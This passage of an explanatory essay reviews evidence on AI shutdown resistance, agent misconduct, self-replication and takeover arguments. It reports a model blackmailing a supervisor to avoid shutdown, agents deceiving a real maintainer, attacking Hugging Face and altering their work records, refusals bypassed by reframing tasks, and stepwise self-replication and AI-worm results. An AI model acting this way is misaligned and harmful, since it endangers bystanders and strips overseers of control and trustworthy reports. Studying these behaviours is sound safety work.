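The DeepMind team concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a "survival drive" does. The last row of the table is good evidence for this, because none of the three models resisted after handing in its answers. A model that valued its own survival as a final goal would have had as much reason to resist then as before.

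But an agent that resists shutdown because it has work to finish is doing what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. The agent with letters to transcribe also had no use for survival after its deadline. One reader of the DeepMind post made this objection, arguing that the models had inferred that staying on would help and had acted on it, and that clear instructions worked only because the models currently give more weight to following instructions. Developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance.

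One of the researchers replied that a model may reason that shutdown would stop its assigned task, or training may have made it inclined to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The researcher thought reasoning about the task was enough to explain everything in the test. The reader answered that this reasoning was already the problem, because a more capable system would notice that it applied to many more tasks.

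They agree about what the models did but disagree about what it implies. The results are reassuring where somebody has foreseen the conflict and said which instruction comes first. They are less reassuring for long tasks, where an agent may meet conflicts that nobody foresaw. The models tried to keep running only until they had finished some sums, and nothing in the results suggests that they were aiming to get more computers or make copies of themselves.

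Two other tests fit this explanation less well. In a 2025 Anthropic test, which Thorstad also describes, the company's Claude 4 model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5pm. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In the other test, researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models a task that would lead to the shutdown of a different AI model. Fortune (2026) reports that all seven acted to protect the other model, and that the researchers saw models deceive, disable shutdowns and move model weights elsewhere. Protecting the other model did not help finish the assigned task, so that cannot be why they did it. They might have taken the scenario for a test of whether they would harm another system, or they might have learned from human writing to protect others like themselves.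 Either tendency could make an AI system harder to switch off without being a survival drive.

### How much can a staged test show?

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews the quality of such evidence in 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, including self-preservation and strategic deception. Three of the reviewers separately rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all the important parts of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They settled differences by majority vote.

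The review rates loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence, and gives the same rating to self-preservation, deception and exploiting flaws in a scoring system. The rating reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, and is not an estimate of probability. No study did well on the third question.

The shutdown tests are open to doubt on all three questions. Palisade meant to measure resistance to shutdown, but the results also depend on how a model ranks two conflicting instructions. Solving sums is a narrow sample of the tasks an agent might be doing when someone wants to stop it. Gemini's written reasoning also often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. It did so in 33 per cent of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply, and in 89 per cent of such runs when Gemini had been told in advance to comply. A model that treats the notice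 as a puzzle may try to solve it, and might behave quite differently if it took the notice as a real person's request to stop.

The review may give alarming findings too much weight, because Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention. On the other hand, they assessed only systems available up to mid-2025, which they describe as a generation behind. They also point out that it may be impossible to run a realistic test of the most dangerous behaviour responsibly, since the researchers would have to let the harm happen. In July 2026 two organisations came close to running such tests by accident.

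### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities. In one exercise, it gave seven models a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. AISI let them use the live internet and turned off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual traffic, found that an agent had been acting against real people outside the simulation, and stopped every run within an hour.

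AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined.

Most of the actions in these ten cases belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the cases were not independent. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the volunteer in charge to accept it, but he refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered coming back under another name. It also left messages inviting other agents to cooperate, along with accounts for them to use, which later agents found and used. Part of its work therefore outlasted its own run,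 although no model had copied itself.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had seen no clearer case of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to. Unlike a worm with fixed behaviour, this agent changed its story in response to an opponent. It failed because people noticed, though AISI says that in several cases it failed only narrowly.

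The agents did all of this to solve the challenge they had been assigned. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted limits. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but says this cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents also broke rules when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

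It is less clear whether the agent knew that its actions were forbidden. Nobody had told it not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people, because AISI had not thought such instructions necessary. The agent's attempt to look harmless suggests that it expected people to object. But it was playing the attacker in a hacking exercise, and AISI cannot yet say when it understood that the people were real. If it thought the whole internet was part of the exercise, it might have tried to fool the maintainer in the same way, which would be less sinister but equally dangerous to the maintainer.

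### The attack on Hugging Face

Earlier that month, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. ExploitGym's developers say that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises are impossible to solve through the specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

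METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. Investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. They found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to leave messages for each other and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and got deep into its systems before the company locked them out on 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible, and that the agents were operating under reduced safeguards.

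Most of the agents that began this had impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct proof for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about the exercises and concluded that a second program would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. So instead of handing in the proof right away, they looked for a way to deceive that program, and hundreds of them came to think that Hugging Face might hold information about how the program worked.

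OpenAI had not set up any such checking program, and METR believes that the agents could have passed by submitting the proof they already had. Seven hundred agents therefore attacked a real company to get past an obstacle that did not exist. A planner that is wrong about its surroundings can harm people who have nothing to do with its task.

The behaviour also did not have to spread from one agent to the next. Agents had been leaving each other messages in June, and on 6 July OpenAI replaced the system they were using, which erased everything there. The agents in the attack started after that. Two of their message boards appeared within about five hours of each other, and the founder of the second did not know about the first. After the messages were erased, the same models met the same kind of obstacle and found the same way round it, whereas a worm outbreak ends once every copy is removed.

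### What were they after?

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their work would be scored, rather than to steal answers. It examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, each of which could have several reasons. In their written reasoning, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. Sixty-six showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials, and 44 were partly just exploring.

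These counts are rough. The records were so long that METR had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. METR found that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. It also did not have time to check the list of motives closely.

The 66 agents are the best evidence in these cases that agents sought more than their tasks needed. Some wanted access because it might be useful to somebody later, and they often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. They also took over a customer's rented computer at another company because it gave them easier access to the internet, and by 13 July they had administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems. METR does not know what, if anything, they did with those rights. Such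 access is the kind of all-purpose resource that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts agents will collect. But none of the large projects METR lists was an attempt to make more agents or copy the models.

The agents did not put their own survival first either. Many volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin or end their own run, so that others could learn from the result. One that still had a lot of computing time left was reluctant, but then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It seemed to have lost its chance of passing, so it had little to gain by continuing. Another agent prepared an experiment on the scorer but removed it before finishing, because it estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and might spoil its own task in more than 20 per cent.

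The agents' generosity is harder to explain. OpenAI scored each agent on its own task, and Salib expects agents with goals of that kind to treat even exact copies as rivals. But METR saw no agent take from the shared pool while steering others towards its own task. One researcher told METR that the models had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which may explain the generosity. If so, an agent that spreads by making copies might have less trouble keeping them loyal than Salib supposes, at least when the copies have had the same training.

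### Rules as obstacles

The agents knew that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another acknowledged this too, but continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of some private data because it considered this manipulative. But of the agents that had been using the message board for some hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined the attack. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

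The instructions said clearly that an agent should use only the specified flaw and that any other method would fail, so ambiguity explains much less here than in the shutdown tests. The warning about failure may have undermined the rule, because it gave an agent that cares only about its score a reason to avoid being caught. The agents put great effort into altering the records of their own work, and about 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained successful small-scale alterations. As far as METR could tell, the agents did this to fool the imaginary scorer and hardly ever considered hiding from people. An agent planning a treacherous turn would have cared mainly about hiding from people and little about the scorer.

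A simpler explanation than a desire for power fits most of what happened. Training had produced agents that try very hard to pass, many of them had tasks that nobody could pass honestly, and they could see others cheating. This is consistent with Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument that an ordinary goal would be enough to produce such behavior.

It is uncertain how common such behaviour is. The 1,200 agents were a small minority of those that OpenAI had started, and METR studied only agents that had used the message board, so its figures are little help in explaining why the rest did not. Several people at OpenAI told the investigators that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The investigation that METR had agreed with OpenAI did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse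 in other circumstances.

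## Can present AI systems copy themselves from machine to machine?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face left messages for one another but did not copy the models they ran on. By late 2026, several models had copied themselves in laboratory tests, where researchers told them to do so and the machines had no working defences.

To replicate, an agent has to reach another machine, move model weights there, get them to run, and leave the copy able to do the same. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in 2025, similarly divides the job into obtaining money or computers, taking the weights from wherever their owner keeps them, installing them elsewhere, and keeping them running for a long time. The five leading models they tested succeeded at many of these parts, but Black and colleagues judged that none was yet a credible threat.

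*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This is a low standard, since a model that completes a task only 7 per cent of the time meets it. RepliBench also scored each part separately, and an agent that completes each of four parts 80 per cent of the time will complete all four only 41 per cent of the time.

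Other early tests combined some of the parts but gave the agent a second machine. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported this kind of self-copying in 2024. The next year they tested 32 systems, and 11 succeeded. Air and colleagues say that one system with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts. They also cite tests by AISI in which success at replication tasks rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, although no model tried to replicate unprompted.

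### Breaking in was the easier half

In May 2026 Palisade Research published the first self-copying experiment in which the agent also had to break into another machine. In more than 1,000 runs, Air and colleagues told an agent to break into a particular web server, find login details there, and install a working model with the software and instructions that make it an agent. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

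Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse. Opus 4.5 reached 16 per cent, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached 81 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 did so 33 per cent of the time. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which has only 27 billion parameters, also reached 33 per cent. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it.

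These rates exclude refusals, which were common for some models. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, so its success rate across all runs was only 15 per cent. The same rate for Opus 4.6 was 73 per cent. The Qwen models' refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could get past them by describing the task as a hacking competition or a safety test.

The Claude and GPT models did not copy themselves, because their weights stay on their developers' computers. The researchers instead had them install Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model whose weights were already on the first machine. Opus 4.6's 81 per cent success rate therefore measures how well it can break into an easy target and set up somebody else's model, not whether it could steal its own weights from Anthropic. The model it installed was also weaker, managing the same job only 19 per cent of the time.

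The three Claude models failed at different points:

| Runs that got this far | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not refuse | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Took full control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Moved the weights there | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the software that runs them | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Got an answer from the copy | 2 | 6 | 29 |

All three models could break in almost every time. Opus 4 usually failed to move the weights, and Opus 4.5 usually moved them but could not get the copy to respond. Nearly all the improvement that year was therefore in ordinary system administration, a skill developers want their models to have.

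The open-weight models had more trouble at the start. Qwen3.6-27B took control of the target in 28 of 48 runs, moved the weights in 27 of those and got them to run in 16. Qwen3.5-122B took control in 30 of 47 runs but produced a working copy in only nine. It had to start a second agent to do the copying, and that agent often failed to start or could not find the model's files. Air and colleagues attribute most such late failures to agents running out of room for their working notes or to transfers taking too long, rather than to a lack of ability. Better software might fix both problems, but a copy operating alone in an unfamiliar network would face them too.

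### From one copy to the next

A copy that answers requests may still be unable to copy itself. To test this, Air and colleagues saved the machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself and used them to attack new targets with different weaknesses. The copies succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts at the second step and 6 per cent at the third. These rates again exclude refusals, which made up 78 per cent of runs at the third step.

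The researchers also ran one chain of copies without intervening. They gave Qwen3.6-27B its instructions once, on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India, breaking in through a different weakness each time and passing on the original instructions. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy was still working. A single chain shows that this is possible, but not how often it would work.

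Whether such copies would multiply depends on R, the average number of successors each one leaves. A copy that succeeds in 6 per cent of its attempts needs about 17 attempts to replace itself before anyone removes it, while one that succeeds in 33 per cent needs about three. Air and colleagues say each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so three attempts might take a few hours. But the copy would also need three suitable machines within reach, and in these tests the researchers had supplied the target and told the agent where it was.

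Each target had one easily exploited weakness, no defences, and login details stored where real websites rarely keep them. It also had one or two of the expensive graphics processors (GPUs) that run large models. Air and colleagues acknowledge this and think the main difficulty outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines with such processors that an agent can reach and break into. They did not test whether an agent could do that.

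### What did adapting to each machine gain?

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that spreads through a network by using a language model to examine each machine, choose an attack, and try something else if it fails. The team, from the University of Toronto and partner institutions, released the worm 15 times on a simulated company network of 33 machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices, and left it alone for seven days each time.

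On average the worm copied itself to 20.4 of the 33 machines, or 62 per cent. The copies made further copies for an average of about five generations. The worm identified the right weakness in 82 per cent of attempts but took full control in only 44 per cent. Once it had control, it installed a copy of itself 88 per cent of the time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that a single attack succeeds from start to finish at about 37 per cent. The worm made up for failed attacks by trying again. When one copy gave up on a machine, another could attack it later by a different route, and copies shared any passwords they found.

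Guan and colleagues contrast their worm with older ones, whose programmers chose every way in beforehand. But they did not release a fixed worm on the same network, so their experiment does not measure how much the ability to adapt helped. The machines had many different weaknesses, and a worm with one way in would have reached only the few with the weakness it exploited. A fixed worm with a large library of well-tested attacks would be harder to beat. On published flaws, it might even have done better than the agent, which often chose the right attack but wrote it incorrectly. Such mistakes caused 66 per cent of the failures to take control.

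Adapting should help most when the weakness is a mistake someone made in setting up a particular machine, because a fixed worm cannot include an attack for a mistake nobody has described. The agent took control about as often in these cases (55 per cent, averaged across machines) as with published flaws (52 per cent). This is the study's best evidence that reasoning about each target was useful.

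Three machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training. The worm could look up public descriptions of these flaws, and it took control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm with fixed code could use the same descriptions, but only after its author wrote and released a new version. The AI worm could therefore leave owners less time to repair a newly published flaw.

Reasoning also made the worm slow. Each target took hundreds of calls to the language model, and the worm needed about five days to reach half the network, whereas classic worms spread in minutes or hours. At first, the number of infected machines grew at a roughly constant rate rather than doubling at regular intervals, possibly because new copies added no computing power. All the copies shared a fixed pool of processors outside the network, which could answer about ten requests at a time for each experiment.

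Because the pool supplied the reasoning, copies in the main experiment did not have to install a language model. Guan and colleagues tested this step separately on machines with GPUs, giving the worm full control from the start. It installed itself with a working model in 22 of 32 attempts (69 per cent). Without the model, it succeeded in 30 of 32, so getting the model to run was again an obstacle.

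The researchers also wrote special tools for the copying, because the agent kept making errors without them. Their worm is partly a conventional program, and a language model handles what that program does not cover. Several times, the worm rewrote its own code after an attack or an attempt to copy itself had failed, although the researchers had not planned this or told it to improve itself.

Every machine on the network had at least one weakness and could reach every other machine, and none had software to detect or stop an attack. Guan and colleagues call this a worst case, and expect that even a basic division of the network into separate parts would greatly limit the worm. They also deliberately left the worm unable to hide, a limit that a criminal would have no reason to impose, so it left traces that defenders could look for.

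### Copying to avoid being shut down

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Shanghai AI Laboratory test that gave agents a reason to copy themselves without telling them to. Each agent's task was to keep its service available to users on a shared group of computers. An automatic process then kept shutting down copies of the service to free resources. Starting more copies in the same group did not help for long, because the process shut those down too. To succeed, the agent had to set up a separate group.

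Of the 21 model versions tested, 18 started at least one additional copy in some runs, but only seven set up a separate group that kept the service going. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most often, in 70 per cent of its runs. Qwen-2.5-72B started copies in 80 per cent of its runs but never set up a separate group. In one run that Liu and colleagues describe, it responded to a falling number of copies by repeatedly raising the number to nine in the same group, much as a worm with fixed code keeps trying a way in that no longer works.

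Other models made too many copies. Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded three copies in 80 per cent of its runs but completed the task in only 20 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once set up a stable new group, saw that the old one was still shrinking, mistook this for failure and set up another group. An agent can therefore expand more than its task requires just because it misjudges whether the task is finished.

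This experiment tested the agents' judgement more than their ability to replicate. They already had permission to use the computers, and the management software could start a copy from a stored file with one command, so they did not have to break into any computers or move any model weights. Adding copies is also a normal way to keep a service available. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and later ones might plan better.

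Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that bears on whether a model would copy itself to protect its own goals. Researchers further trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model took an opportunity to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. This is evidence that such a motive can affect behaviour, but because the researchers set up both the motive and the opportunity, it is weak evidence of how often the motive would arise in ordinary use.

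### Television boxes

The machines in Palisade's tests had processors costing thousands of dollars. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic examined whether a model could spread through much cheaper devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes, which are common and often badly protected.

The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that Anthropic tested parts of the self-replication process in separate experiments. In one, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, set up the software for running a language model on eight of nine kinds of hardware. In another, researchers ran the model Gemma4-26B across 15 connected television boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, which is about 17 minutes for a 300-word page.

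A third experiment tested spreading between machines, using eight simulated Android devices that Anthropic had deliberately left open. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout, because it takes up more than a terabyte, which is more than the devices could hold. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundredth of its size, on the devices instead. None of the other open-weight models that Anthropic tried could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

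So GLM-5.2 did not replicate, and the models small enough to fit on the devices could not complete the task. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic said its tests left out some security steps and that models under 30 billion parameters struggled to complete the task from start to finish. It projected that if such models kept improving at their past rate, they would be able to replicate by the end of 2026, and versions that spread by carrying their own weights would follow soon after.

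The projection is plausible in terms of ability, since Palisade had already seen a 27-billion-parameter model succeed a third of the time on a large processor. But as Tom's Hardware points out, a more capable model does not necessarily run faster on a television box. Anthropic estimated that, at the speed it measured, Gemma4-26B would need 71 to 150 hours to prepare one new device. The estimate for Qwen3.5-9B was 28 to 51 hours.

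### Could something this slow and this large spread?

A model usually needs between half a byte and two bytes of memory for each parameter. A model with 27 billion parameters therefore needs at least 13.5 gigabytes, and one with 9 billion needs at least 4.5. The television boxes had 4 gigabytes each, so Anthropic had to spread one model over 15 of them. Tom's Hardware notes that many similar boxes have less memory.

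Copies of an AI agent can work at the same time, so the threat is less remote than their total working time suggests. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices, about as many as the largest recent network of hijacked devices contained, would take around 6,300 years of agent time even at 28 hours each. But suppose 15 devices run one copy of Gemma4-26B, which prepares a new device every 71 hours. After 15 × 71 hours, or about 44 days, it has enough devices for a second copy. Two million devices would hold about 133,000 copies. Reaching that number takes 17 doublings, or roughly two years at this rate.

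Two years is still very slow, and that figure holds only if nobody removes any boxes. If defenders broke up the average group of 15 within 44 days, each copy would leave less than one successor on average and the population would shrink. iXBT's *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian article on the study, reports that internet providers cleared 92 per cent of Mirai, an earlier network of hijacked devices, in 14 days. Anthropic estimates that even if a swarm of two million boxes survived, it would have only about as much computing power as 40 data-centre processors.

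A worm does not need a model on every device. In the Toronto experiment, small machines sent their queries to machines that could run the model. A worm could also use ordinary code for routine steps and use the model only when something unexpected happened, which Tom's Hardware considers a more realistic worry. Such a worm would still need some large machines. Guan and colleagues estimate that the chip company Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them able to run their model. But Air and colleagues say only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable processors.

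Moving the weights might also reveal a worm. Slammer fitted into one small packet, whereas the Qwen model in Palisade's test took up about 119 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit a second, and over 13 hours from a home that can upload 20 megabits a second. Anyone monitoring a home or office network would have a good chance of noticing, though such transfers are routine in a data centre that already runs AI models. Palisade's agents also used several methods to move the weights, and some downloaded them, unprompted, from the public site where Alibaba had posted them. Monitoring only for weights leaving the first machine would have missed those copies.

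### What do the copies inherit?

If an agent copies its weights exactly, the copies don't differ, so selection can't favour some over others. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), the artificial-life researcher Arend Hintze looked for ways language models might evolve. He used a tiny model, with about 1.2 million parameters, that had memorised one short program. Running the program trains a new model to memorise the same text, so the text is both executed and copied, like von Neumann's tape.

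The tiny model sometimes made mistakes when it wrote out its program. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and all the altered ones failed to reproduce. When Hintze added comments that had no effect on the program, one model had a harmless error in a comment, and all 20 of its offspring inherited the error. Such models can therefore evolve in principle, and selection improved them in later experiments.

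Hintze also had other language models write such replicators. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, but none of the 18 models he ran on local machines did. Writing a tiny replicator is much easier than reproducing a large model by training a new one. When Hintze tested teaching with a small but real language model, he found that it would take billions of tokens and days of computing, and the child would acquire only part of its parent's knowledge. He considers this method infeasible for large models at present, and expects that current models are large enough that it would be easy to detect them spreading secretly.

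For now, the practical way for a capable model to reproduce is to copy its weights, so the weights themselves cannot evolve. Copies can still pass on information. iXBT reports that when Anthropic had each copy of Qwen3.5-9B leave its successors notes about what had worked and failed, the share of successful attempts rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to 84 per cent in later ones.

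## Does intelligence make runaway expansion different in kind?

An AI system that copies itself needs machines, electricity and time, just as a worm does. Some researchers still think intelligence would make its expansion a new kind of event, while others expect a faster or more stubborn version of a familiar one. "Different in kind" could mean at least three things that people could test:

- A defence that stops the system once will fail later, even though nobody has weakened it.
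- The outcome depends on strategy, so nobody can forecast it from a growth rate.
- The system can remove limits that bind every replicator without intelligence.

An expansion could be catastrophic without meeting any of these tests. Plague bacteria, which cannot plan, killed a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and mirror bacteria might do worse.

### The argument for a new kind of danger

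In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe the expected result in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The improved machines would find further improvements and quickly leave human intelligence far behind.

In a 2006 draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. With too few layers, every chain reaction died out. After one more layer was added, each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly more than one other atom to split, and the reaction kept growing by itself. A small difference of degree changed how the whole reactor behaved, as happens to a replicator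 when R rises above one.

Self-improvement might have no such threshold. If each improvement led to another 0.9 times as large, all the later ones together would add only nine times as much as the first. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) points out that technology already helps people improve technology, and that feedback loops can run at very different speeds.

Yudkowsky also described how a superintelligence with no physical means of acting might acquire them. It could design proteins, email their DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes DNA to order, and pay somebody to mix the results or trick them into doing it. The proteins would form simple molecular machines that could build better ones. In this scenario the AI itself creates a replicator like gray goo.

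Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes an AI that is far better than people at strategy, persuasion, hacking and inventing technology. Such an AI could prepare in secret until it had a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take control of the world. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add that people should not expect to foresee how they would lose, just as someone playing the best chess program can expect to lose without being able to predict its moves.

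The chess comparison depends on both sides starting with the same pieces. An ordinary player will beat a program that starts with too few. So the argument also needs the premise that an AI could gain enough money, machines and allies for its intelligence to matter before people stopped it. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* fits a more gradual picture, in which different types of catastrophe dominate at each level of an AI's "intelligence power".

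### Does gray goo need AI?

Some people in online discussions of nanotechnology argue that gray goo could not wipe out humanity unless an AI controlled it. Suppose someone builds a machine that drives one kilometre west, makes a copy of itself and repeats. If a fault makes one copy drive only a metre each time, it will reproduce far more often than the others, and its descendants will soon outnumber theirs. The machines could do a lot of damage this way, but anyone who found one could scrap it, because it would not resist. On this view, a swarm could not take everything from a society that was defending itself unless it could outwit the defenders.

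One reply is that a replicator's designer can do the thinking beforehand. A computer virus is not intelligent, but its author may have spent months looking for the flaw it exploits. Someone could likewise design an ant-sized machine that has a poisonous bite, hides in dark corners, and sends a few copies elsewhere before anybody notices. The machine would follow fixed instructions, but these would be based partly on its designer's guesses about how people would respond.

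Others reply that a fast replicator might spread before defenders had time to outwit it. A single copy that doubled every hour would become about 5 × 10²¹ copies in three days. At a milligram each, they would outweigh all life on Earth, so they would run short of material or overheat before then. Even so, unprepared defenders would have only a few days to invent a defence and build enough of it. A replicator also would not need to eat everything to do harm. For example, a mould that used up the carbon dioxide in the air would starve plants without touching them.

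Engineers could also prevent the mutation in the first example by encrypting the instructions so that one wrong bit scrambled all of them. Almost every altered copy would then be useless. This would make an accident less likely, but it would also stop a hostile swarm from evolving in response to its enemies.

The claim that gray goo needs AI is too strong, because a human designer might supply enough foresight. The claim is more convincing for a long struggle, because a swarm with fixed instructions will keep making the same mistake after people have found it. Its designer, or some other planner, would then have to release a new version.

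### How long does a defence last?

Researchers could test whether a defence becomes less effective under repeated attack by releasing a system against it many times and recording how often the system gets through. A worm whose code never changes would succeed at the same rate throughout. An evolving population could succeed more often over time, as the bacteria in the tray of antibiotics did, so intelligence isn't necessary for a defence to become less effective. But a planning agent could improve within the life of a single copy, and if it had read about the defence, it could be more likely to succeed on its first attempt.

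An intelligent agent can get past obstacles so much faster than a replicator without intelligence that, for someone who has to build the defence, the difference may as well be one of kind. In the earlier example, a population making a billion copies a day would take nearly three million years to get past an obstacle that required three simultaneous changes. An agent that understood the obstacle might make all three in an afternoon.

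A planning agent's advantage applies only to obstacles it can understand well enough to get around. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and trying them all at a trillion a second would take about ten billion billion years. An agent may steal the key instead, but in that case the protection around the key has failed, not the cipher. A defence can also hold against a planning agent if there is no easier way around it.

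The experiment also keeps the defence fixed, whereas in practice people repair it. If an agent finds one new opening a week and the owners close each within a day, it will have an opening about one day in seven. If the owners take a month, it will nearly always have several. How long a defence lasts therefore depends on how fast the agent learns to find openings and how fast the owners learn to close them.

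### Strategy and growth rates

Slammer's probing rate and the number of vulnerable machines were enough to predict roughly how fast the worm would spread. Similar measurements would be much less useful for predicting a planning agent's growth, because the agent might stay at ten copies for a year while it saved money and then start ten thousand at once. A low growth rate during that year would not mean the danger was small.

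*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models another reason why early growth can mislead. Agents try to break into computers, and those that succeed can add new agents to the population. If agents work alone, whether the population grows depends on each agent's ability, not their number. If they collaborate and larger groups succeed more often, the population can take off only if it exceeds a critical size. Growth can then continue unchecked, even though no single agent has become more capable.

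For example, suppose N collaborating agents leave an average of R = 1.5N/(N + 100) successors each, a formula invented for illustration. The critical size is then 200 agents. With 150, R is 0.9 and the population shrinks, while with 250, R is about 1.07 and it grows. Experiments with a few agents at a time would never reveal the danger, but the 1,200 agents that found one another before the attack on Hugging Face would be well above the critical size. Nobody has measured such a threshold for real agents.

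Animals without any strategy can also have a threshold like this. In what biologists call the Allee effect, a small herd may die out because its members cannot find mates or fight off predators, while a larger herd of the same species survives. But agents that know about the threshold could wait to act until there were enough of them, and defenders could cut the agents' communications to keep each group below it.

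Growth rates still matter once an agent has chosen a strategy. If the best plan it can find leaves R below one, its population will shrink. If copying takes a day, no strategy will produce ten thousand copies from one in an hour. But strategy helps determine the growth rate and when growth begins, so forecasts from past numbers are unreliable.

### Energy, chips and experiments

Humans are the best evidence that intelligence can remove limits. People have drawn power from splitting atoms, sent machines to other planets and deliberately wiped out smallpox, and as far as anyone knows, no other species has done anything like this. Evolution has also removed seemingly fundamental limits. Photosynthesis, for example, let living things draw energy from sunlight, though it took many millions of years to appear.

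A planning agent still needs energy and chips, and still produces waste heat. A superintelligent swarm consuming the biosphere would face the heat limit that Freitas calculated, and would have to work more slowly or find a more efficient process. An agent short of chips may find a way to rent processors, or write software that needs fewer of them, but a new chip factory takes years to build.

Experiments set another limit. Suppose a new material needs ten rounds of testing, each with two weeks of thought and two weeks in the laboratory. People would finish in 40 weeks. An AI that could think instantly would still take 20. If it also predicted the results well enough to need only three rounds, it would finish in six. Good predictions therefore help more than fast thinking here, but the AI needs data to make them, some of which may have to come from experiments that nobody has done.

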